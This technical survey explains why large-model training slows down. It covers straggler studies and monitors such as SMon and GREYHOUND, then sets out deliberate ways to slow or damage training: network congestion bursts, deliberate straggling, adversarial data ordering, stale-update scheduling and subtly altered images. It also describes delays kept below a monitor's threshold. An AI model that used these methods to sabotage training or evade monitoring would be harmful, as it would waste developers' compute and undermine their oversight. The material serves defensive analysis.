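Developers of large models divide every training step among many workers. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses "worker" to mean one GPU and the program that controls it. The way the developer divides the work determines how long the other workers have to wait for a late one.

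Data parallelism gives every worker a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. The workers calculate their own gradients and then average them, and nobody can start the next step until the average is ready. The step therefore takes as long as the slowest worker:

step time = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

where tᵢ is the time that worker i needs. If 1,000 workers take 1.0 second and one more takes 1.3, every step takes 1.3 seconds. The average worker is only 0.03% slower, but the run is 30% slower, and each of the 1,000 punctual workers sits idle for 0.3 seconds per step.

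Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself into stages of a few consecutive layers. Each worker holds one stage and passes its results to the next. To keep all the stages busy, the program splits the batch into microbatches and sends them through one after another. In a simplified pipeline with 4 stages and 8 microbatches, where each stage needs 1 second per microbatch, the last microbatch finishes after 11 seconds. If one stage needs 1.3 seconds, it finishes after 13.4 seconds, 22% later. With more microbatches the delay approaches 30%, because filling and emptying the pipeline takes a smaller share of the total time.

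Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer across a group of workers, each of which holds part of the layer's weights. The group has to combine its partial results after every layer, so a slow worker delays the others many times within one step. Wu, Wang and colleagues explain in *GREYHOUND* (2025) that developers often keep such a group inside one machine, where communication is fastest.

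Large runs usually combine these methods, so a delay in one worker spreads to others. A slow worker in a tensor group slows its pipeline stage, which leaves other stages idle, and every other copy of the model has to wait for the late pipeline's gradients. According to *Guard* (2026), a paper on monitoring large training runs, one underperforming GPU can delay a whole cluster.

Instead of waiting for late gradients, the program could ignore them or apply them a step or two later. Lin and colleagues report that few developers of large language models do either, because they worry about accuracy.

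### Five months of jobs at ByteDance

Lin and colleagues at New York University and ByteDance studied 3,079 jobs that trained language models on at least 128 GPUs between January and May 2024. About 18% of the jobs used 512 GPUs or more.

To measure the lost time, Lin and colleagues simulated how long each job would have taken without stragglers. ByteDance's profiling tool records when each calculation and data transfer starts and ends, normally for a tenth of a job's steps. Operations of the same kind should take equally long on every worker, so they replaced the recorded times with one typical value for each kind. They used the mean for calculations, because every worker would have the average load if the work were shared evenly. They used the median for transfers, because a few extremely slow ones would distort the mean. They then replayed the job on a simulated timeline, starting each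 operation as soon as the ones it depends on had finished.

The slowdown S is

S = T / T_ideal

where T is the simulated time with the recorded delays and T_ideal is the simulated time with the typical values. The share of GPU time wasted is 1 − 1/S. S resembles a slow-down factor, except that it compares a job with a perfectly balanced version of itself instead of with an undisturbed run. As a check, Lin and colleagues slowed one worker on purpose by three different amounts. The measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, and the simulation gave 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98.

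Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. They wasted 10.4% of all the GPU hours in the study, equivalent to an overall slow-down factor of about 1.12. The worst-affected tenth of jobs each wasted at least 21.3% of their GPU hours, and about 1% of jobs wasted at least 45%.

Broken machines seldom caused the slowdowns. When Lin and colleagues corrected only the slowest 3% of workers in the simulation, they recovered more than half of the lost time in only 1.7% of the straggling jobs. Those jobs had an average slowdown of 3.04, compared with 1.28 for straggling jobs in general. In most slow jobs, nearly every step was slow by about the same amount, so a temporary fault was unlikely to be the cause.

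The usual causes were built into the jobs. One was the last pipeline stage, which turns the model's output into predictions over the whole vocabulary and calculates the loss. If a developer gives every stage the same number of layers, the last stage has to do this work as well as run its layers. In a test job with nine layers per stage, the extra work took more than nine times as long as an ordinary layer. The last stage accounted for most of the delay in 39.3% of jobs. Dividing the layers by hand made the test job 9.9% faster, but the last stage still took longer than the others.

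Uneven text lengths were another cause. ByteDance's system fills each microbatch with texts up to a fixed total length. The computation needed for attention, the part of the model that relates the words in a text to one another, grows with the square of the text's length. A single text of 32,000 tokens needs about 32 times as much of this computation as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, though both fill a microbatch. The long texts land on different workers from step to step. Lin and colleagues found signs of this problem in 21.4% of the straggling jobs, and those jobs had an average slowdown of 1.34. Dividing the texts among workers by expected computation raised the speed of one job by 23.9%.

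Garbage collection, in which a program automatically clears memory it no longer needs, also caused delays. In Python it can pause a worker for hundreds of milliseconds, and workers pause at different times. If each of 1,000 workers had a 0.1% chance of pausing during a step, at least one would pause in 63% of steps. One job ran 12.6% faster when all its workers cleared their memory together every 500 steps. ByteDance leaves this option off by default, because a job that collects garbage too rarely can run out of memory and crash.

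Lin and colleagues built part of this analysis into a monitor called SMon, which estimates slowdowns after each profiling session. It shows the workers in a grid coloured by slowdown, with pipeline stages along one side and copies of the model along the other. A faulty machine, an overloaded last stage and uneven text lengths each produce a different pattern. SMon alerts the engineers on call when an important job slows down significantly, and they use the pattern to guess the cause. In its first month it helped them trace three cases to faulty machines, one to uneven text lengths and one to badly divided layers.

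The study covers only 38.2% of the cluster's large jobs and 56.4% of their GPU hours. Lin and colleagues discarded jobs with damaged or unreadable records, jobs that had restarted more than 15 times, and jobs that their simulation couldn't reproduce to within 5%. They warn that they may have underestimated how common and severe stragglers are.

### A cluster where the network was to blame

Wu and colleagues, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, reached a different diagnosis. They examined 27 jobs that ran on 512 to 1,024 GPUs in July 2024, in a shared cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs. Fail-slow faults hit 16 of the jobs (59%), and the average delay was 34.59%. Network congestion alone slowed 13 of the 16, and the other three had several problems at once. The faults lasted 72 minutes on average.

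In one 1,024-GPU job, congestion cut training speed by 80% about an hour after the start. An overheating GPU then reduced it to a tenth of normal, and congestion later returned for about two hours.

Wu and colleagues also ran many identical small jobs around the cluster as probes. Only 6 of 392 jobs on a single machine slowed down, but 43 of 107 jobs that spanned four machines did, 42 of them because of congestion. In an earlier version of the work, *Falcon* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of transfer times was 29% of the mean for links between machines, but only about 2% for the fast links between GPUs in one machine.

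Differences between the clusters explain part of the disagreement about causes. ByteDance used its cluster only for training and gave it spare network capacity, and Lin and colleagues saw no delays from jobs competing for resources. In the other cluster, training jobs shared network links with all kinds of work, and Wu and colleagues traced one probe's slowdown to other jobs on the same link. Sharing may not be the whole explanation, since Wu and colleagues' contacts at other companies described similar faults on clusters with a single user.

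The two teams also counted different things. Wu and colleagues looked for temporary faults, which change the time per step. Their detection system, GREYHOUND, treats a change of less than 10% as jitter, and they class garbage collection and uneven text lengths as normal fluctuation. An overloaded last stage slows every step from the beginning, so there is no change to detect. Lin and colleagues compared workers with one another, which reveals these lasting imbalances. The 42.5% and the 59% therefore measure partly different problems, and one cluster could have both. The 59% is also much less certain, because it is based on 27 jobs, whereas Lin and colleagues had 562 jobs of at least 512 GPUs.

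### Fixing delays without asking about intent

If slow jobs are this common, any particular one is probably an accident. Suppose someone attacked one job in every 1,000 in a cluster like ByteDance's, where 42.5% of jobs already run at least 10% slow. Attacks would then account for fewer than one in 400 slow jobs.

The remedies don't depend on intent either. GREYHOUND starts by ignoring a slowdown, then shifts work away from slow GPUs, then rearranges the job so that the heaviest traffic avoids congested links, and finally restarts the job on healthy machines. It moves on to the next remedy once the time already lost equals the time that remedy would take. Restarting comes last because saving a checkpoint of a model with 100 billion weights can take nearly 100 minutes, which is longer than the average fault lasts. In a test on 256 GPUs, Wu and colleagues created faults on purpose. GREYHOUND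 handled them like any others and made the slowed job run 1.58 times as fast.

Some operators do not record how long each training step takes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 machines and 504 GPUs that trained Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion weights. Three machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job, and operators repeatedly excluded at least two of them for training slowly. Without step times, the operators noticed slow machines only by comparing one session with another. Timing each step would probably have exposed the machines sooner, whatever had slowed them. A mismatch between number formats in the project's own software also slowed training, and correcting it made training 13.7% faster.

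These studies are good evidence that accidents cause most delay, but much weaker evidence of how often sabotage happens, because none of the teams tested for it and Lin and colleagues didn't try to explain every slow job. Intent also matters after the repair, because replacing a part usually ends an accidental fault, but an attacker who still has access can cause another one. Insiders do sometimes interfere with training, and ByteDance dismissed an intern for doing so in 2024.

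### Delaying steps on purpose

An attacker can create the kind of congestion that Wu and colleagues found behind most of their slow jobs. In *LoRDMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied networks that let machines read and write each other's memory directly, as many training clusters do. When a queue fills up in such a network, the switch signals the machines and switches that feed it to pause, and the congestion can spread to unrelated traffic. Senders then cut their speed quickly and raise it slowly. Wang and colleagues showed that short bursts of hostile traffic can therefore cause much longer slowdowns, even for transfers that share no link with the bursts.

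They tested the attack, with permission, on eight servers belonging to the video company Kuaishou. It reduced the speed of the exchanges that GPUs use to combine their results by 18.23% to 56.12%, depending on the type of exchange. The tests timed only communication, so they don't measure how much training would slow down. If communication took up a fifth of each step and none of it overlapped with calculation, steps would become about 4% to 26% longer. Real jobs overlap much of their communication with calculation, which would reduce the delay.

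An operator would struggle to tell this attack from ordinary congestion. According to Wang and colleagues, existing tools mostly search for the traffic that competes with the victim's in a congested queue, but the hostile traffic may not be in that queue. The bursts can also be too short for coarse monitoring to detect.

Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Noisy Neighbor*, measured a larger effect between programs that share one network card. Hostile activity in one container (an isolated environment for running software) cut the bandwidth of another by up to 93.9%. They ran standard network benchmarks on two servers and did not train a model. Large training jobs are less exposed to this attack, because they had whole machines to themselves in both clusters that Lin and Wu studied. The attack by Wang and colleagues needs only a shared network, like the one in Wu and colleagues' cluster. On a private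 network, the attacker would first have to gain control of machines inside it.

Federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train one model together without pooling their data, gives outsiders a more direct way to cause delay. A server sends the model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. In the synchronous version, the server waits for every client it has selected, so one client can delay the whole round by returning its update late.

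*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) lists deliberate straggling as a separate attack. The server can give less weight to clients that are repeatedly late, or drop them, but this also penalises honest people with slow devices. The paper calls the balance between limiting the attack and treating these people fairly "a key design challenge". A late client doesn't need to send anything false, so checking the content of its updates won't reveal the attack.

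Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also describe radio jamming, which can delay an honest client's updates or stop them from reaching the server. A server that continues without slow clients avoids the wait but risks a less accurate model.

Using late updates may do little harm. In an experiment in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), about four in ten workers sent old gradients. The paper's defence caught none of these workers and averaged their gradients with the rest, but the model performed as well as before. Models trained with several older defences did perform worse, because those defences used only some of the gradients, or just one.

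*A Little Is Enough* dismissed stalled training as uninteresting to attackers. *FedLesScan* (2022), a paper on slow clients in federated learning, similarly notes that malicious clients can straggle on purpose but can do more damage by poisoning the data or the model. An attacker who only wants a delay may still prefer straggling, since operators expect some clients to be late.

### Delays that step times don't reveal

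An attacker who knows how a developer monitors step times can choose a delay that the monitor won't flag. An attack that made every step 9% longer would stay below GREYHOUND's threshold but add 2.7 days to a 30-day run.

Lin and colleagues' simulation takes its typical values from the job's own workers, so if every worker is equally slow, the typical values are slow too and S stays at about 1. The profiling records also leave out data loading, and slow storage was one reason the simulation failed to reproduce some jobs. Lin and colleagues dropped any job where the simulation's error exceeded 5%, so their figures may omit some of the jobs that late data delayed most, whether the delay was accidental or deliberate.

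| Type of delay | Lin and colleagues' simulation | GREYHOUND |
|---|---|---|
| One worker slow from start to finish | Detects it | Probably misses it, because the step time doesn't change |
| Congested link for an hour in mid-run | Detects it if the sampled steps include that hour | Detects it if steps become at least 10% longer |
| All workers equally slow throughout | Misses it | Misses it |
| Steps of normal length that teach the model less | Misses it | Misses it |

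A faster monitor or a lower threshold would not help with the last type of delay. The poisoned images that delayed learning in Bouaziz and colleagues' Adam runs, for example, take no longer to process than clean ones, so a developer who timed the workers would find no delays in processing. The slower learning would show up only in the loss curve, and the developer would recognize it only if they knew how quickly the model should have been learning.

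## Can changing the order of data slow training?

Training can slow down even when every step takes the normal time and every example is genuine, because the result also depends on the order of the examples. Shumailov and colleagues built an attack that exploits this. The attacker controls only the order in which the model trains on the data, and doesn't have to add, alter or mislabel any of it.

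The attack exploits the assumption that batches arrive in random order. When they do, the errors of individual batches cancel over time. An attacker who chooses the order can make many consecutive errors point in the same direction.

### How the attacker picks an order

The attacker controls a component between the stored data and the model, such as the disk, the storage manager, the operating system or the software that draws the random batches. In the black-box version, the attacker can't see the victim's model and knows nothing about the data in advance.

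During the first epoch, the attacker passes the batches to the victim unchanged, but records them and uses them to train a surrogate model, which estimates how the victim's model behaves. When the victim was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, the surrogate was LeNet-5, a much smaller and less accurate network. From the second epoch on, the attacker computes the surrogate's loss on every recorded item, sorts the items by loss and delivers them in the chosen order.

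Sorting by gradient would fit the theory better, but it takes much more computation. Loss is a usable substitute because badly wrong predictions usually produce large gradients and correct ones produce gradients near zero. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every model, but in their tests, reshuffling by a surrogate model's losses worked as well as reshuffling by the victim's own.

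They tried four orders based on loss. Two run from low to high and from high to low. "Oscillating inward" takes items alternately from the two ends of the sorted list and works towards the middle, and "oscillating outward" starts in the middle and works towards the ends.

The attacker can apply these orders to whole batches or to single examples. Batch reordering changes the sequence of batches but not their contents. Batch reshuffling moves examples between batches, so that one batch may hold only easy images and another only hard ones. Both use every example once per epoch, so a count of how often the model saw each example would look normal. Batch replacement lets the attacker repeat some examples and leave others out. Shumailov and colleagues used replacement to plant backdoors, by finding genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of a tampered batch. Their slow-down experiments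 used reordering and reshuffling.

### Why order matters

Two steps are enough to show the effect. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two batches at the starting weights θ₁, and let H₂ be the curvature of the second batch's loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. The first step moves the weights by −ηg₁. The program computes the second gradient at this new position, where it is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁. After both steps the weights are

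θ₃ ≈ θ₁ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

If the batches swap places, the middle term stays the same but the last one becomes η²H₁g₂.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and batch A has the loss (θ − 1)² while batch B has the loss (θ − 5)². The best weight for both is 3. Starting from 3 with a learning rate of 0.1, A followed by B moves the weight to 2.6 and then to 3.08. B followed by A moves it to 3.4 and then to 2.92. The difference is small, but it grows when similar batches arrive together. If the two kinds of batch alternate, the weight stays within 0.4 of the optimum and eventually swings about 0.22 to either side of it. If 100 copies of A arrive before 100 copies of B, the weight settles at 1 and then moves to 5, where it is when the epoch ends.

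For a whole epoch of N batches, Shumailov and colleagues write

θ_N+1 = θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ Hⱼgₖ + O(N³η³)

The double sum has one term for each pair of batches, and their order determines which batch contributes its gradient and which contributes its curvature. The attacker wants an order that makes this sum counteract the ordinary step.

Shumailov and colleagues prove, for a model with one weight, that putting the largest gradients first can make the sum larger on average. If the gradients follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a sufficient condition is

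σ/μ ≥ √π (h_max/h_min − 1)

where h_max and h_min are the largest and smallest curvatures. If the curvature varies by a factor of 1.5, the standard deviation must be at least 0.89 times the mean. This helps explain why reordering whole batches does less damage than reshuffling examples. Averaging 32 randomly chosen examples leaves the mean gradient unchanged but divides the standard deviation by about 5.7, so intact batches differ less from one another and the attacker has less to sort.

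The proof covers less than the experiments do. It assumes the curvature is always positive, which isn't true of neural networks, and it concerns the size of one term, not training time. The expansion is accurate only if the weights move little during an epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 32 takes about 1,560 steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, the terms the expansion leaves out could easily outweigh the ones it keeps.

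The formula also describes plain stochastic gradient descent, which discards each gradient after one use. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. With a momentum of 0.9 and two fixed gradients, two steps move the weights by η(1.9g₁ + g₂) in one order and by η(g₁ + 1.9g₂) in the other. The difference is now proportional to η instead of η², so it is much larger when the learning rate is small, although later steps partly even it out. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) identifies a first-order effect of this kind in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Adam also uses past gradients in later steps, so the second-order formula may understate how much order matters in practice.

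### A bias that more steps don't remove

Shumailov and colleagues give a second argument, based on a standard guarantee that training will eventually find a point where the gradient is small. With a fixed learning rate, after t steps,

min E‖∇L‖² ≤ (L(θ₁) − L*)/(ηt) + (Mη/2) E‖∇Lᵢ‖² − E[∇L · b]

The left side is the smallest squared gradient found so far. ∇L is the gradient on the whole dataset, and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient on one batch. L* is the lowest possible loss, and M limits how fast the gradient can change. The bias b is the expected batch gradient minus the true gradient. With random batches, b is zero and two terms remain. A longer run shrinks the first, and a lower learning rate shrinks the second.

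If the attacker selects batches whose gradient errors point opposite to the true gradient, ∇L · b is negative and the third term raises the bound. That term doesn't contain t or η, so training for longer doesn't directly reduce it.

A higher bound means that progress is no longer guaranteed, but training may still progress. An attacker who must use every batch once per epoch also can't keep the bias pointing one way, because the biases of all the batches would add up to zero if the weights barely moved during the epoch. Reordering therefore works only if the steps are large enough to move the weights some distance within an epoch, so lowering the learning rate should weaken the attack. An attacker who replaces data doesn't face this cancellation.

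A two-parameter example fits this account. Shumailov and colleagues generated points from the line y = 2x + 17 with random noise and trained a model to recover the slope and intercept. With the points in random order, the model reached the optimum. With the points sorted by error and one point per batch, the parameters kept circling the optimum. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the swings in the intercept much wider. With four points per batch, the swings died down and the model converged. Since such a simple model is vulnerable, the weakness must lie in the training procedure, not in the complexity of neural networks.

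### One attacked epoch

In one test, Shumailov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and attacked only the tenth. They compared six versions of the attack, including one that filled each batch with images of a single class.

The single-class version did the most harm and largely reset the model's progress. A model that sees only cats for a few steps, and then only trucks, learns to predict the current class and forgets the previous one. ResNets also adjust their internal values using averages over the current batch, and a one-class batch would distort those averages. Shumailov and colleagues report that attacking a single epoch can degrade training for more than 90 epochs.

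The 3% loss of accuracy that remained at epoch 100 after low-to-high batch reordering is weak evidence of lasting damage. In related experiments on the same dataset, Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation of test accuracy in vision tasks at 1% to 3%, so chance differences between two runs could produce a gap of 3%. The error bars in the one-epoch experiment show how accuracy varied between batches and don't measure how much it would vary between repeated runs. Training also stopped at epoch 100, when accuracy might still have been slowly recovering. Several runs with and without reordering, continued until the curves flattened, would distinguish a long delay from permanent harm.

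The size of the delay is also uncertain. Shumailov and colleagues give no slow-down factor because they didn't count the epochs each run needed to reach a target accuracy.

### When the attack never stops

If the attacker keeps reshuffling the images in every epoch, the model becomes useless. ResNet-18 normally reached 90.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32, but the reshuffled runs peaked at 26% to 31% in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only watching. In nearly all later epochs, accuracy was close to random guessing.

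Batch reordering had a much weaker effect, and its size depended on whether the data changed between epochs. The attacker reused the batches or examples recorded in the first epoch in one set of runs, and worked with freshly drawn data each epoch in the other. The table shows the change in best test accuracy, in percentage points, across the four orders and three batch sizes. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and AG News is a set of news articles to sort by topic.

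| Attack in every epoch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches reordered, recorded data | −15.0 to −9.9 | −24.6 to −18.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 |
| Batches reordered, fresh data | −1.6 to +0.3 | −3.2 to −0.2 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Examples reshuffled, recorded data | −78.4 to −59.5 | −64.8 to −44.2 | −38.7 to −1.1 |
| Examples reshuffled, fresh data | −80.0 to −55.3 | −61.7 to −13.2 | −53.6 to −1.6 |

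The large losses from reordering recorded batches may have little to do with order. Training programs usually crop and rotate each image at random every time they use it, so that the model can't memorise one version. An attacker who replays recorded batches repeats the same crops and rotations. The models in those runs scored above 99% on the training images and much worse on the test images, as they would if they had memorised the training images. AG News has no crops or rotations, and reordering made almost no difference there, even with recorded batches. The experiments didn't include a run that repeated the same cropped and rotated images in random order, which would have isolated the effect of order.

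The results with fresh data also suggest that the 3% loss from a single reordered epoch was at least partly due to chance. The CIFAR-10 model never lost more than 1.6 points when fresh batches were reordered in every epoch, so it shouldn't lose 3 from one such epoch. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the table uses each run's best model rather than its last.

Reshuffling examples is much more reliable. It worked on fresh data and mostly worked on text, though the results on AG News varied widely and the inward-oscillating order had little effect there. An attacker who wants only a delay would have to limit the reshuffling. A single reshuffled epoch sets the model back but lets it recover. Reshuffling every epoch ruins the model, and the developer would probably notice within a few epochs.

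### What ordinary shuffling prevents

Standard training programs shuffle the data before every epoch. This defeats an attacker who can only rearrange stored files or publish a dataset in a harmful order, because the program draws its own random order afterwards.

Shuffling does not help if the attacker controls the shuffle or any step after it. Shumailov and colleagues list the software that draws random batches as one place an attacker could hide. A compromised disk or operating system could also return different examples from the ones the program requested. The developer's code would then shuffle correctly, but the result would never reach the model. The defence therefore has to cover both the source of the randomness and the path from there to the model.

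This attack requires a lot of control over a machine. Someone with that control could probably slow training more simply by delaying the data, but changing the order has the advantage of leaving step times normal.

Developers can also use a bad shuffle by accident and not notice. Marin, an open project that trains language models, found "shuffling pathologies" in the final stage of training its 32-billion-weight model. The program had ordered the data with a linear congruential permutation, which jumps ahead by a constant amount each time and wraps around at the end. With ten items and a jump of three, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. Every item appears once, but the order has a regular pattern that can line up with patterns in the data. The Marin team switched to a Feistel-based shuffle, which uses a mixing method from encryption. If experienced developers can overlook a poor shuffle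 for that long, they could also overlook a malicious one.

### Whether the attack would work on language models

Large language models usually see most of their pretraining data only once. The attack of Shumailov and colleagues spends a full epoch collecting data, so it could not begin before a one-epoch run ended. An attacker who knew the data in advance, for instance because the developer used a public dataset, could avoid this delay, but that requires more knowledge than the black-box attack does.

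Reordering batches should also achieve very little when the batches are as large as BioMatrix's, which held 1,024 sequences each. If those sequences were random and independent, the batch gradients would vary only 1/32 as much as the gradients of single sequences, compared with about 1/6 for batches of 32 images. An attacker could still do harm by moving sequences between batches, for example by grouping all the text in one language or on one subject.

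Research on orders that help training shows that order alone can affect pretraining. Much of it concerns curriculum learning, which presents easy examples first. In one experiment, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) shuffled the data that a curriculum-trained model had seen up to its best checkpoint and trained a new model on it. The new model did better than one trained on the full dataset in random order, but worse than the curriculum-trained model. So part of the curriculum's benefit came from the choice of data and the rest from the order. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) similarly found that changing only the order of the datasets affected the results of multilingual pretraining.

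*TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025) comes closest to measuring speed. It used a language model with 10 million weights to score training samples by loss, then used the scores to decide when to train a model with 1 million weights on each sample. The larger model's role is much like that of the attacker's surrogate, but the aim was to help training. The small model reached its best average performance after about 1,500 steps, compared with about 2,000 in random order. By these figures, random order took 1.33 times as many steps. However, the researchers tested the models only every 500 steps, so the difference is just one testing interval.

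Larger models may be less sensitive to data order. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three curricula based on linguistic difficulty in the Pythia family of language models. All the models went through the same broad phases of learning. In the smaller models, random order produced noisier gradients and more signs of instability late in training, but these differences were smaller in the larger models. Sorting by difficulty also changed when the models saw each type of source, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of source timing.

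The clearest evidence of harm comes from training runs that repeat their data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) varied only the order of the data, keeping the model size, the amount of distinct data and the number of repetitions fixed. The order of shards (large pieces of the dataset) within an epoch hardly mattered. Replaying each shard many times in a row before moving on to the next raised the loss far more than returning to it once per epoch. An attacker who controlled the order across several epochs could therefore harm the model without changing how often each shard appears.

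Consecutive replay also nearly closed the gap between the model's loss on unseen text and its loss on text it had already trained on. Developers often take a small gap as a sign that the model isn't memorising its data, but here the gap shrank while the loss on unseen text got worse.

None of these studies searched for the most harmful order, so they can't rule out a strong attack on pretraining. But their results suggest that rearranging a single, well-mixed pass is unlikely to have a strong effect. Fine-tuning is probably more vulnerable, because it often uses smaller batches and passes through the data several times.

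### Changing when updates arrive

In asynchronous training, an attacker can change the order of the updates instead of the order of the data. Several threads (separate streams of work within a program) share one copy of the weights, and each applies its updates as soon as they are ready. A slow thread may therefore apply a stale gradient, which it calculated for a much older version of the weights.

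Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018), in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*, proved that an attacker who controls the scheduling of threads can use this to slow learning. Their example has a single weight x and the loss x²/2, so the gradient is x and the best value is 0. Two threads calculate a gradient at the starting point x₀. The attacker pauses the second thread while the first takes τ steps with learning rate α, then lets the second apply its old gradient. Without random noise, the weight is then

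x = ((1 − α)^τ − α) x₀

With x₀ = 1, α = 0.1 and τ = 100, the first thread brings the weight to 0.00003, and the stale update then moves it away from the target to about −0.1. An undisturbed run gets within 0.1 of the target in 22 steps. If the attacker repeats the attack, every 101 updates make as much progress as 22 undisturbed ones, a slow-down factor of about 4.6. Doubling the delay to 200 steps roughly doubles the factor. The model keeps approaching the optimum, so in this example the attacker only delays training.

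A lower learning rate protects the developer but also slows training. With α = 0.01, the stale update in the example does no harm, but 100 steps cover only about two-thirds of the distance to the target. For convex problems, which have a single valley, Alistarh and colleagues also proved that a suitably low learning rate limits the slow-down to a factor of roughly √(τn), where τ is now the longest delay and n is the number of threads. With 8 threads and a maximum delay of 200 updates, the factor is roughly 40 instead of 200. They add that asynchronous training is usually fast in practice, because nobody chooses the delays maliciously and hardware keeps them short.

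In *Game of Threads*, Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) used stale updates to damage a neural network. In their setting, a customer trains a model on someone else's server inside an enclave, a protected area that the server's operating system can't read or alter. The operating system still decides when each thread runs. In the simplest attack, it pauses a thread early in training, when the learning rate is 0.1, and releases it after the other threads have reduced theirs to 0.001. The late thread then makes an update with a learning rate 100 times too high.

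The researchers tested this on a ResNet-18 that had trained for 350 epochs and classified over 90% of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. They simulated the attack by applying the malicious updates directly to a saved copy of the model. A few updates could reduce its accuracy to that of an untrained network, though one was usually not enough. Checking the training data would not have exposed the attack, because the data were genuine.

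Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that the loss jumps after the malicious update and then, unless it diverges completely, slowly falls again as honest training continues. They treat this recovery as a failure of the attack, since a model that recovers before training ends is as good as one that was never attacked, so they time the attack for the very end of the run. Someone who wanted to cause delay would attack earlier, and the damage would be the time spent recovering, but Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues don't report how long recovery takes.

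Both attacks need training that accepts late updates, which Lin and colleagues found to be rare among developers of large language models.

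## Can altered data, starting weights or training code slow training?

Shuffling undoes a harmful order but doesn't repair altered examples, so an attacker who alters some of the training data before a run starts may slow training without access to the victim's machines. An attacker who gets into the training software has more options, such as rearranging the starting weights or disturbing every update.

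### Images that are hard to learn from

Chen and Li (2023), in *Stealthy Energy Consumption-oriented Attacks on Training Stage in Deep Learning*, altered training images so that a classifier would need more epochs but end up about as accurate. This is the only attack on training time in the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues. Chen and Li imagine a customer who gets a dataset from a third party and trains on rented cloud machines, so every extra epoch adds to the bill. The attacker can only replace some of the images with altered copies.

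Chen and Li assume that a model finds useful features quickly when it trains on clear images, which it classifies with high confidence, and more slowly when it trains on ambiguous ones. Their attacker trains a surrogate model and then adjusts each chosen image until the surrogate gives the correct class only a slightly higher probability than the others. In the most extreme setting for CIFAR-10, the target is 15% for the correct class and about 9.4% for each of the other nine. The label stays correct, and the attacker discards any altered image that the surrogate misclassifies.

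The adjustment repeats one small move:

p ← clip[ p − α · sign(∇ₚ L(F(x + p), ỹ)) ]

Here x is the original image, p is the change to it, F is the surrogate and ỹ is the set of probabilities the attacker wants. L measures how far the surrogate's output is from ỹ. Each round changes every pixel value by α = 0.001 in the direction that reduces L, and the clip keeps the total change to any value within 0.2. The attack runs for at most 200 rounds. Chen and Li print a plus sign before α, but their description of the attack fits a minus. In their example image of a truck, the typical change to a pixel value is about 0.036, or 4% of the range if values run from 0 to 1.

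The attacker altered 2%, 10% or 18% of the training images. In some tests the victim trained a ResNet-50, the same architecture as the surrogate, and in others the victim trained an architecture the attacker didn't know.

### Training to a target accuracy

In the first set of tests, the victim trained until the model reached a fixed accuracy. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Chen and Li tried eight targets from 86% to 93%. They mildly altered 18% of the images, aiming for a 60% probability for the correct class, and report that training took 26% more epochs on average. The model's best accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. With a stronger alteration, aiming for 20%, training took 32% more epochs. With 10% of the images mildly altered, it took about 10% more epochs and the best accuracy didn't fall.

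Averaging the published figures for the individual targets gives somewhat larger increases of 30%, 41% and 17%. Chen and Li don't explain the difference.

The published percentages also show how long the clean run took, because each one is a whole number of epochs divided by the clean run's total. For the 92% target, for example, every percentage is a multiple of 1/56, so the clean run took 56 epochs. The epoch counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in this way.

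| Target accuracy | Clean run | 18% of images mildly altered | 18% of images strongly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 12 epochs | 13 | 15 |
| 87% | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| 88% | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| 89% | 16 | 24 | 30 |
| 90% | 26 | 36 | 44 |
| 91% | 38 | 56 | 54 |
| 92% | 56 | 88 | 83 |
| 93% | 101 | 113 | 123 |

Most poisoned runs took longer, but the size of the delay is uncertain. The clean run first reached 87%, 88% and 89% accuracy in the same epoch, which looks like a lucky jump. That jump makes the poisoned runs seem especially slow at 89% accuracy, and the paper's abstract takes its 88% increase in epochs (30 instead of 16) from that comparison. At 91% and 92% accuracy, the mild alteration caused a longer delay than the strong one, so the gap between their averages may be chance. Chen and Li give one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs.

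Altering 2% of the images did not reliably slow training. Across three architectures and eight targets, the strong alteration made training faster in 7 of 24 cases, compared with 2 of 24 when the attacker altered 18% of the images. The attack also worked on architectures that the attacker hadn't used. With 18% of the images strongly altered, the average increase was about 20% for ResNet-18 and 30% for VGG-13, an older design.

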